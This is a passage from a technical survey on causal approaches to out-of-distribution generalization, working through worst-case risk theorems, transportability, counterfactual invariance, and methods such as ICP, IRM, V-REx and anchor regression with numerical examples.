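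Schölkopf and colleagues compared the prediction with results from three other studies. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that the comparison supported it, and that later work found similar results for language tasks. The comparison is modest evidence because it reuses results from studies with other aims, but the prediction was not obvious.

Anticausal problems also show that a classifier can't always use only the causes of the label. Every pixel in a picture of a digit is an effect of the label, so a classifier that excluded effects would have no inputs.

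### A stable formula can still have a large error

In the river example, least squares on both inputs gives each a weight of 1/2. The prediction $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ has error $(N_Y - N_2)/2$, so its mean squared error is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$. With rainfall alone, the error is $N_Y$ and the mean squared error is 1. Adding the gauge therefore halves the mean squared error in training.

Now suppose the town replaces the gauge with one that measures the distance from a bridge down to the water. Its readings fall when the river rises, so $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + N_2$. The error of the old formula becomes $X_1 + \tfrac{3}{2}N_Y - \tfrac{1}{2}N_2$, with a mean square of $1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5$, while the error of the rainfall formula stays the same.

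Another environment has the original gauge, but a dam releases water at irregular times, which raises the variance of $N_Y$ to 100. The error is then $(100+1)/4 = 25.25$ for the formula with both inputs and 100 for the rainfall formula.

| Environment | Rainfall and gauge | Rainfall only |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gauge reversed | 3.5 | 1 |
| Irregular dam releases | 25.25 | 100 |

With the dam in place, the rainfall formula is still the best estimate that rainfall allows, but rainfall now predicts the river poorly. A predictor fitted to this environment would put almost all its weight on the gauge and have an error of 0.99. Causal predictors therefore keep the right formula when the target becomes noisier, but their error rises and can be much larger than that of a predictor that uses an effect.

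Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in $Y$ to vary only within a finite range, but let the equation for $X_2$ change in any way. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the formula with both inputs has an error of about 250 billion. Only the causal predictor has a finite worst-case risk over these environments.

### The worst-case theorem

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $S$ be a set of inputs for which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in every training environment, and let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every distribution with that same relation between $Y$ and $X_S$, subject to a technical condition. With squared error as the loss, the predictor

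$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$$

has the lowest worst-case risk over $\mathcal{P}$ of any continuous predictor.

To prove this, let $f$ be any rival predictor and $Q$ any distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. Construct a distribution $Q'$ in which $X_S$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution as under $Q$, but the remaining inputs are independent of both. $Q'$ also belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, because the relation between $Y$ and $X_S$ is unchanged. Under $Q'$ the remaining inputs are noise, so $f$ cannot have a lower risk than $f_S$. The risk of $f_S$ is the same under $Q'$ as under $Q$, because $f_S$ ignores those inputs. So for every environment there is another in which the risk of $f$ is at least as high as the risk of $f_S$ in the first, and the worst-case risk of $f$ therefore cannot be lower than that of $f_S$.

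In the river example, $Q'$ describes a broken gauge whose readings vary as much as before but are unrelated to the water. The formula with both inputs then has an error of 2, while the formula with only rainfall still has an error of 1.

The theorem requires only invariance, and causation gives a reason to expect it. If the environments result from interventions on variables other than $Y$ and there are no hidden confounders, the set of direct causes of $Y$ satisfies the invariance condition. Christiansen and colleagues extend the result to models with hidden confounders, provided that at least one of the possible interventions makes the inputs independent of the confounders.

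Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also looked for this pattern in gene activity, using 160 ordinary samples and more than a thousand gene-deletion experiments. They predicted one gene's activity from that of others, holding out one experiment each time for testing. In 39 problems, the held-out experiment had altered a gene whose activity was a cause of the target's, and an ordinary regression still predicted well. The regression did worse in 269 other problems, where the experiment had altered a gene whose activity was strongly correlated with the target's but did not cause it.

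### When the changes are limited

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is very large. It includes environments where every input outside $S$ has become useless or misleading, and many real changes are milder than that. Suppose that the gauge can only slip up or down by at most $C$, so that $X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2 + c$ with $c$ between $-C$ and $C$. A predictor that gives weight $b$ to the gauge and $1-b$ to rainfall has a worst-case error of

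$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + b^2C^2.$$

The best weight is $b = 1/(2 + C^2)$.

| Largest slip $C$ | Best weight on the gauge | Its worst-case error | Equal weights | Rainfall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25.50 | 1 |

For any fixed limit, a predictor that puts some weight on the gauge beats the purely causal one, but the best weight shrinks towards zero as the limit grows. Christiansen and colleagues prove the general result that the causal function has a lower worst-case error than any other linear predictor if the interventions can vary the inputs without limit in every direction.

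Relying on an assumed limit on the size of interventions is also risky. The best predictor for one set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case over any smaller set within it, but it can do worse outside the set. For example, a town that plans for slips of up to 1 would give the gauge a weight of 1/3. If the gauge then slips by 3, the error is 1.56, compared with 1 for rainfall alone.

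Varied training data can have a similar effect without any causal analysis. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) calculate that ordinary least squares, when it pools environments with different slips in this model, gives the gauge a weight of $1/(2+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the slips across environments. Pooling data from one gauge that reads 1 too high and one that reads 1 too low therefore produces the best predictor for slips of up to 1. This depends on the gauges varying in training. If the environments differed only in how noisy the river was, pooling would not lower the gauge's weight for this reason.

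Average error may also be a better criterion than worst-case error. Let $X_2 \leftarrow \gamma Y + N_2$, where $\gamma$ has mean 1 and variance $s^2$ across new environments. The equal-weights formula then has an average error of $0.5 + s^2/2$, so rainfall alone does better on average only if $s^2$ is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for pooled regression. Dropping the effect never raises the average error when the link between the target and its effect averages zero across environments. If that average is not zero, dropping the effect is sure to help only when the link varies enough.

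### Effects that remain reliable

An effect of the target can be a safe input. If regions differ only in rainfall and all use the same kind of gauge, the formula with both inputs has an error of 0.5 in every region. Leaving out the gauge would double the error with no benefit.

The Markov blanket of a target variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know these, no other observed variable improves the prediction. But some members of the blanket may have an unstable relation to the target. Pfister and colleagues define a stable blanket, which contains the direct causes and any other members of the Markov blanket that can be used safely. They prove that regression on this set has the lowest mean squared error of any regression that generalizes to the unseen environments.

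The stable blanket depends on what changes between environments. In the river example, it contains rainfall and the gauge if only the rain differs, and rainfall alone if the gauges differ. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues explain that such a set may include a direct effect of the target if including it does not open a path between the target and whatever distinguishes the environments.

This also resolves the problem with digits. If people write 7s the same way everywhere, and 7s are equally common everywhere, the shape of the digit is a stable effect of the label, but the colour of the paper may not be. The same reasoning supports using a cow's shape instead of the pasture, although neither causes the label "cow" in the way that rain causes a high river.

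### Selection diagrams and transportability

To decide which inputs are safe, someone has to state which mechanisms may differ between two environments. A selection diagram does this by adding a node $S$ to a causal graph, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ. A missing arrow is the stronger assumption, because it means the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments. Schölkopf and colleagues trace the idea to 2011 work by Pearl and Bareinboim.

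A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine its value in the new environment. Suppose a trial finds that a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in patients under 60 and by 2 points in older patients. At the trial hospital, 80% of patients are under 60, so the average benefit is 8.4 points. A second hospital differs only in the ages of its patients, which means that $S$ points only to age, $Z$. The effect there is

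$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where the star marks the second hospital. If 30% of its patients are under 60, the average benefit is 4.4 points, and nobody needs to repeat the trial. But if the second hospital also gives the drug in a different form, $S$ points to survival as well, and the trial no longer determines the answer.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with cases where the training data and the selection diagram don't fully determine a predictor's risk in the target domain. It finds the highest risk the predictor has under any structural causal model that fits both. If the diagram's assumptions are true, the actual risk can't be higher. Distributionally robust optimization also prepares for the worst case, but it considers the distributions within some distance of the training distribution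 instead of those the diagram permits.

One of their examples has ten yes-or-no causes of a target $Y$. The target is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, except that a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A variable $W$ records the hidden factor, with more mistakes in some environments than in others. Another variable, $Z$, equals $Y$ in 90% of cases and $W$ in the rest. The equations give these error rates:

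| Inputs | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

The predictor with the lowest training error fails in the new environment because $W$ has become useless there. The causal predictor is stable, but its error is four times that of predicting from $Z$, an effect of the target $Y$. Since $Z$ copies $Y$ in nine cases out of ten, its error can never exceed 10% while its mechanism stays the same. The worst-case theorem still holds, because it also covers environments where the mechanism of $Z$ changes. If we also know that this mechanism is fixed, we can rule out the environments in which $Z$ would predict $Y$ poorly.

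An unchanged target mechanism does not always determine the prediction, even in principle. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, describe panels of people who choose which moral questions to answer. People with the same values answer a question the same way on every panel. But their values also affect which questions they choose, so the most likely answer to a question may change on a panel with a different mix of people. The training data then narrow down the best prediction for a new panel without fully determining it.

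### Counterfactual invariance

So far the argument has used only intervention, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses the third, counterfactuals. It starts from a common test of language models, in which a tester changes something irrelevant in a text and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, the tester might replace a comedy actor's name in a film review with a romance actor's and see whether the predicted star rating changes.

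Let $Z$ be the irrelevant attribute, here the genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ means that the predictor, $f$, gives every such version of a text the same rating:

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, apart from cases with probability zero. This is a level-3 requirement because it compares the same review under two genres, only one of which is real.

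Nobody can observe both versions, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The condition depends on the direction of causation:

| How the data arise | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|
| The target influences the text, as a reviewer's rating does | Independent of $Z$ among cases with the same $Y$ |
| The text influences the target, and a hidden confounder links $Z$ and $Y$ | Independent of $Z$ overall |
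| The text influences the target, and the way cases were selected creates a purely spurious link between $Z$ and $Y$ | Independent of $Z$ among cases with the same $Y$ |

An example of the second row is predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful. The text influences the votes, and book buyers may be both more positive and more generous with their votes than other customers.

A learner can add a penalty for violating the relevant condition, but penalizing violations of the wrong one can increase its error. Suppose half the films are comedies, of which 90% get good ratings, and half are horror films, of which 10% do. The words that express an opinion indicate the rating correctly 80% of the time in both genres. A classifier that uses only these words satisfies the first condition and has an error of 20%. It violates the second condition because it predicts good ratings for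 74% of comedies and 26% of horror films. A classifier that met the second condition would have to predict good ratings equally often in both genres. Its error rates for the two genres would then add up to at least 80%, so its overall error would be at least 40%.

The same example shows when invariance helps. The best classifier for the training data follows the genre and is wrong 10% of the time. If the link between genre and rating disappears in a new collection, its error rises to 50%, while the invariant classifier's stays at 20%. If the link persists, invariance only doubles the error. Whether the link counts as spurious therefore depends on how the classifier will be used, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst.

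They also prove a guarantee for shifts that change only the non-causal link between $Z$ and $Y$, while the causal relations and the distribution of the target stay the same. Under certain conditions on how the data arise, the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk of all invariant predictors in the new environment. When the text influences the target and a hidden confounder is present, the guarantee requires the effects of the text and the confounder to be additive. The guarantee doesn't cover predictors that aren't invariant, which may do better if the link persists.

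It is unclear how much of this depends on level 3. The conditions in the table are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and they also follow from a weaker level-2 requirement that the predictions have the same distribution whichever value someone sets $Z$ to. A predictor can meet that requirement even if changing the genre raises the predicted rating of some reviews and lowers that of others. The difference matters for how individual cases are treated. If $Z$ is a person's sex, for instance, counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness. But a learner with ordinary data can enforce only the level-1 conditions.

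### Does out-of-distribution generalization require causal structure?

These results show that causal knowledge can help, but not that it is necessary. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* presents a "statistical necessity theorem" which, according to the paper's summary, states that any learning algorithm guaranteed to generalize out of distribution must encode causal structure, at least implicitly.

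The theorem assumes that a structural causal model generates the data and that features are either causally invariant or spurious. Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk possible under the causal mechanism. The theorem then states that:

- any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a worst-case risk above $R^*$;
- the predictor based on the causal features has a risk of $R^*$ in every environment;
- ERM on a single environment uses spurious features if they are present there, and so fails to generalize.

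The necessity claim depends on the first statement. According to the proof, a spurious feature must have a different relation to the target in some environment, because otherwise it would be "invariant and hence causal". But an invariant feature need not be causal. When only the rainfall varies, the gauge is part of an invariant predictor even though it is an effect of the river. The proof assumes that invariance implies causation, which is most of what a necessity theorem would have to establish.

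The proof also assumes that a changed relation must raise the risk above $R^*$. The river is a counterexample. Let the noise variance of the gauge range from 0 to 2 across environments, with everything else as in training. The relation between gauge and river then varies, so the gauge counts as spurious. Yet the formula with equal weights has an error of at most $(1+2)/4 = 0.75$, while the causal predictor has an error of 1 in every environment. The first statement is therefore false unless the environments include sufficiently harmful changes.

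The second statement is true only if the noise in the target stays the same, as the dam example shows. The third statement is true when the spurious features lower the training risk, but it concerns one method trained on one environment, so it doesn't show what every algorithm must do.

The definition of success is also too weak. Under this definition, an algorithm generalizes if there is some $\varepsilon$ for which its risk is at most $R^* + \varepsilon$ in every environment. If the loss is 0 or 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ works for every predictor, including one that is always wrong. The definition would need a fixed, small $\varepsilon$ to exclude anything.

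A much narrower version of the theorem does hold. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that if the environments include every intervention on the inputs, and the target's mechanism changes only in the amount of noise and within limits, then the predictors with the best worst-case risk are exactly those that use only the direct causes. The restriction to direct causes is necessary because that set of environments is so broad. For smaller sets, other predictors can have guarantees. Group DRO, for example, limits the risk on any mixture of known groups, and its proof does not involve causes.

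The 2026 paper also compares its theorem to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no algorithm can learn well in every possible world without prior assumptions. This comparison supports only a weaker conclusion, familiar from domain adaptation, that something has to connect the old environment with the new one. Causal knowledge can provide that connection, but so can a list of groups or a few labelled cases. To prove that causal knowledge is necessary, one would have to derive the causal model from good performance over a specified range of shifts, as researchers have attempted in some theorems about adaptive agents.

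## Can a learner find the stable relationships from data?

Someone who knows which inputs have a stable relation to the target can use the worst-case theorem to choose a predictor. That knowledge may come from a causal graph or a selection diagram, but often neither is available. Several methods therefore try to find the stable relations by comparing training data from different environments.

If no environment changes the mechanism that produces the target, the target's direct causes predict it in the same way everywhere. So if the relation between the target and some set of inputs differs between environments, a learner can rule out that set as the complete set of direct causes.

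### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, applies this test to every possible set of inputs. The linear version has three steps:

1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress the target on that subset in every environment.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments, and reject the subset if they differ by more than chance would explain.
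3. Report the inputs that belong to every subset the test accepted.

In the river example, the possible inputs are upstream rainfall and the gauge reading. Suppose we have enough data from the training region and one other region for the test to work without error. The result then depends on how the two regions differ.

| Inputs | Other region has more variable rain | Other region has a reversed gauge |
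|---|---|---|
| None | Reject: the variance of the river level rises from 2 to 10 | Accept |
| Rainfall | Accept | Accept |
| Gauge | Reject: the coefficient changes from 2/3 to 10/11 | Reject: the coefficient changes from 2/3 to −2/3 |
| Both | Accept | Reject: the gauge's coefficient changes from 1/2 to −1/2 |
| **Inputs in every accepted subset** | **Rainfall** | **None** |

With more variable rain, ICP correctly reports rainfall as a cause. The subset with both inputs also passes, because the gauge works the same way in both regions, but taking the intersection removes the gauge.

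Taking the intersection is what gives the method its guarantee. Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes, $\hat S$ the reported set and $\alpha$ the highest probability with which the test rejects a subset that really is invariant. Then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the test accepts $S^*$, then $S^*$ is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. The test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so this holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however many other subsets there are. The guarantee doesn't require knowing which variables the environments changed.

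### Why the result is often empty

ICP's guarantee only limits false discoveries, so ICP can satisfy it without finding any causes. With the reversed gauge, the river level has the same distribution in both regions, so a constant predicts it equally well in each. The empty subset therefore passes the test, and because ICP reports only the variables shared by every passing subset, it reports none. To identify rainfall as a cause, ICP needs an environment in which something that affects the river level has changed. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset always passes.

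Near-duplicate inputs have a similar effect. If two nearby rainfall stations record almost the same amounts, the test may accept each station alone as a subset. No input belongs to both subsets, so ICP reports neither station.

If a dam makes the river noisier, the spread of the errors changes for every subset, including the true causes, so the test rejects every subset. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as a reason for using a weaker criterion.

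Peters and colleagues also applied the method to gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity was clearly more variable in the experiments than in ordinary samples, although none of the experiments had altered that gene, so the test rejected the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for a second gene's activity. This makes the second gene a plausible cause, but ICP would report it only if every other accepted subset also contained it.

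Researchers can't produce useful environments by dividing one dataset at random, because the parts would all have the same distribution. Peters and colleagues show that researchers can instead divide it by a variable that the target does not affect, such as one measured before the target. Dividing it by an effect of the target could make the target's relationship to its true causes differ between environments.

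The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so twenty inputs have about a million. Even a small picture has hundreds of pixels, and none of them is a plausible cause of the picture's label.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a search over representations. A representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

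$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_e R_e\big(w(\Phi)\big), \qquad \text{where } R_e\big(w(\Phi)\big) \le R_e\big(v(\Phi)\big) \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e.$$

Here $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$, and $w(\Phi)$ is the predictor that applies $w$ to the features. The sum is lower when predictions are more accurate, and the constraint (the inequality) excludes features whose relation to the target changes between environments. In the river example, rainfall satisfies the constraint, but the gauge alone does not.

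Checking the constraint requires solving a separate optimization problem in each environment for every candidate $\Phi$, which is too slow for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The gradient measures how quickly the risk in environment $e$ would change if we multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1. If the gradient is zero and the loss is convex, no other multiplier would give a lower risk in that environment. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy.

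Suppose we predict the river level as 2/3 of the gauge reading. In the training region, the gradient is zero. In the region with more variable rain, the predictions are too small, and multiplying them by 1.36 would minimize the error. The gradient there is −3.6, so the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 12.6. For the rainfall formula, the penalty is zero in both regions, and it would remain zero even if one region had a noisy dam, because the formula's predictions would still need no rescaling.

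Arjovsky and colleagues show that a more obvious penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, works badly. If a representation shrinks the gauge reading almost to nothing, the best classifier multiplies it by a very large number to compensate. The distance therefore grows as the gauge's share of the representation approaches zero, and falls to zero only when the gauge disappears completely. Gradient descent is very unlikely to find that point, whereas the gradient penalty decreases smoothly towards it.

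### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which they controlled the spurious correlation. They constructed it as follows:

- **Label:** Digits from 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 get the label 1. They then reversed 25% of the labels at random.
- **Colour:** Each digit is red or green depending on its label, with exceptions. The exceptions make up 20% of the first training environment, 10% of the second and 90% of the test environment.

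A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time in any environment. One that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
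| Best possible invariant classifier | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 removed most of the dependence on colour without information about which feature was spurious. However, it did have environment labels, and the two training environments differed in exactly the correlation that later reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features within each class could work equally well here, because the digits and the class proportions are the same in every environment.

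### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method, V-REx, penalizes differences between the risks themselves:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R_e(f) + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, so their variance is 0.0025. The best shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both, so the variance is zero. The errors sum to 0.3 for colour and 0.5 for shape. With $\beta$ times the variance added to each sum, the shape rule has the lower total when $\beta$ exceeds 80.

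Risk extrapolation is named for the shifts it is meant to cover. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest risk in any training environment, protects against mixtures of those environments. A mixture gives each environment a positive weight, so the colour rule's error rate on it is between 10% and 20%. Risk extrapolation also considers negative weights. With a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second, the colour rule's error becomes $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$, which equals its error in the test environment. The shape rule's error stays at 25%. V-REx therefore protects against shifts that continue in the direction in which the training environments already differ.

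Equal risks are the wrong goal if the target is noisier in some environments than in others. The rainfall formula has a much larger error in the region with the dam, so V-REx would penalize it heavily, although it is the causal predictor. One remedy is to subtract from each environment's risk the error that no predictor could avoid there. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) do this for methods that minimize the largest risk, and prove that the guarantee for mixtures still holds.

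### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced, applies to linear models and uses a limit on the size of the shifts. It requires an anchor $A$, a variable that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as the label of the environment. Let $r_b = Y - b^\top X$ be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, and let $\bar r_b(A)$ be the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. With environment labels as anchors, this is the average error in each environment. The method solves

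$$\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r_b - \bar r_b(A))^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_b(A)^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments. The solution minimizes the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused during training, and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

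Suppose that half of the training data come from a gauge that reads 1 too high and half from one that reads 1 too low. If the formula gives the gauge a weight of $b$ and rainfall a weight of $1-b$, the objective is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma b^2,$$

and the best weight is $1/(2+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 4$, the weight is 1/6, which is also the best choice if the gauge may slip by up to 2. As $\gamma$ grows, the weight approaches zero, leaving only rainfall.

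The guarantee does not cover other kinds of change. If someone reverses the gauge, the formula with a weight of 1/6 has an error of 1.5, compared with 1 for rainfall alone. But unlike ICP, anchor regression does not have to decide whether an input is a cause, and it can give an unstable input a small weight when the expected shifts are small.

### Too few environments

All these methods can detect only instability that shows up in the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear models, invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all permitted environments, provided the training environments are numerous and different enough. For $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, which retains $r$ independent combinations of those inputs, the theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments. With ten inputs and a rank of five, it requires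 at least eight.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many training environments IRM needs for classification. In their model, invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. There are also $d_e$ environmental features, whose average values for each label vary between environments. The learner observes a linear mixture of all the features. With more than $d_e$ training environments, IRM with a linear representation finds the best invariant predictor. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features.

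Unstable features can compensate for one another. Suppose that cow pictures differ from camel pictures in the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. In one country, the average difference is 3 units in greenness and 1 in brightness. In another, it is 1 in greenness and 3 in brightness. Each feature is unstable, but their sum differs by 4 units in both countries. If the features vary equally around their averages, the sum passes any test of invariance. A third country with differences of 2 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable too, because it differs by only 3 units there.

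Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when there are too few environments, some predictor of this kind has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM's objective does not rule it out. Photographs may have many more environmental features than there are environments to train on.

Their result for nonlinear representations is worse. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor wherever the training data lie, and like the ERM solution almost everywhere else. The penalty depends only on the training data, so it is tiny. If a sufficiently distant test environment reverses the environmental correlations, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero. This proves that a bad near-optimal solution exists, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. The same argument applies to V-REx and other proposed alternatives.

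### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 can also fail when the full IRM constraint would succeed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. With the original percentages, IRM and its linear version, which IRMv1 approximates, find the same predictor. Kamath and colleagues then let shape disagree with the label in 10% of cases. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table shows half the mean squared error, assuming unlimited data.

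| Environment | ERM | IRM | Linear version of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The linear version does worse than ERM in the test environment because its gradient measures only whether multiplying all the predictions in an environment by the same number would reduce the error. Labels here are 1 or −1. When shape and colour both point to the label 1, the linear version predicts 0.96, although the average label in such cases is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape points to 1 and colour to −1, it predicts 0.29, although the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel in the gradient, which is zero in both environments. Full IRM prevents this by requiring the prediction to be right for each value of the representation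 separately.

In this example, all three predictors follow the shape, so they still choose the same label in every case. The failure affects only their confidence. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, because a relation that is exactly invariant in the population will almost never be exactly invariant in a finite sample.

### When invariance is not enough for classification

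Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that out-of-distribution generalization is harder in linear classification than in linear regression. In regression, enough training points determine a line, which also gives predictions for inputs outside their range. In classification, a label only indicates which side of a boundary a point is on, so many boundaries may separate the training data perfectly and disagree elsewhere. A guarantee therefore needs stronger limits on the shift, such as requiring that the invariant features take no values absent from training.

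Even with that requirement, invariance may not be enough. Suppose an animal's shape scores 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. The background also scores 1 or −1, and usually matches the animal. A classifier that adds half the background score to the shape score is right on every picture, because the background is never large enough to change the sign of the total. Its error is zero in every training environment, so no classifier could do better in any of them, and the IRM constraint holds. If new pictures have stronger backgrounds, with scores of −3 for cows and 3 for camels, the classifier gets every one wrong.

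This problem arises because the shape determines the label completely. If the shape were sometimes misleading, the background would contain extra information about the label, and the value of that information would vary between environments. Ahuja and colleagues solve the problem by adding an information bottleneck, which selects the representation with the lowest entropy among those that satisfy the constraint. The shape score takes two values and the combined score takes four, so the bottleneck favours the shape score.

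A similar weakness affects maximal coding rate reduction, an objective that trains a network to give each class a compact set of features, well separated from those of other classes. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, tested it on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which 95% of the training backgrounds match the type of bird. The network correctly classified 46.84% of test pictures with the wrong background, but only 10.90% of waterbirds shown on land. They then added a requirement, modelled on IRM, that the same coding operator be optimal in every training environment. They prove that a representation using only the background can satisfy this requirement exactly and still misclassify almost every picture once the correlation reverses. The objective depends on how well the classes are separated,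 and an unreliable feature may separate them very well.

### Which relation should be invariant?

IRM also assumes that the probability of the target given the right features is the same in every environment. That can be false even when the features are reliable. In the flu example of label shift, the chance that someone with flu tests positive is stable, but the chance that someone with a positive test has flu depends on the season. If the seasons are the environments, IRM would reject the test as unstable.

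Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the right condition automatically. Their method considers three:

- the features are independent of the environment among cases with the same label;
- the label is independent of the environment among cases with the same features;
- the features are independent of the environment overall.

The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gradually concentrates on the one that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. It did better on Colored MNIST than methods that fix one condition in advance. But its guarantee still requires the kind of knowledge the method was meant to replace, because it assumes that one of three causal structures is correct and that the environments vary enough to distinguish between them.

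### The cost of the search and the strength of the penalty

Even if the data determine the stable features, finding them may take too long. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the one stable direction from a manageable number of examples. They prove that any efficient algorithm for finding it could also recover a hidden sparse pattern in a problem they assume no efficient algorithm can solve. Two environments are enough to construct such a case. The result depends on that assumption, and because the problems are specially constructed, it doesn't imply that typical ones are hard.

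They also calculate how many examples a learner needs in a more regular model, where the spurious features shift by different amounts in each environment. If $k$ of $d$ dimensions are stable, the number required from each of $m$ environments is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ here measures how far apart the shifts are. Doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the distance between the shifts reduces the total to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, provided that their differences affect every spurious direction.

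The strength of the penalty matters too. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse a simple model in which a feature's influence is the product of two weights. A penalty that is quadratic in the weights can eliminate a shortcut at a finite strength, while a quartic one only shrinks it. Suppose a shortcut and a stable feature both start with an influence of 0.9, and the shortcut is ten times as sensitive to the environment. With suitable values for the other quantities in their formula, a quadratic penalty of strength 9.9 reduces the shortcut's influence to zero and the stable feature's to 0.67. A quartic penalty of the same strength reduces them to 0.08 and 0.45. At a strength of 99, the quadratic penalty eliminates the stable feature as well.

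### Two additional environments can be enough

The need for many environments comes partly from what the methods leave open. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify an entire causal graph, however many variables it has and whatever the shape of the mechanisms. Their main conditions are that:

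- the graph has no cycles, and no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones;
- the mechanisms are the same in all environments, and we could calculate the noise exactly from the observed variables if we knew them;
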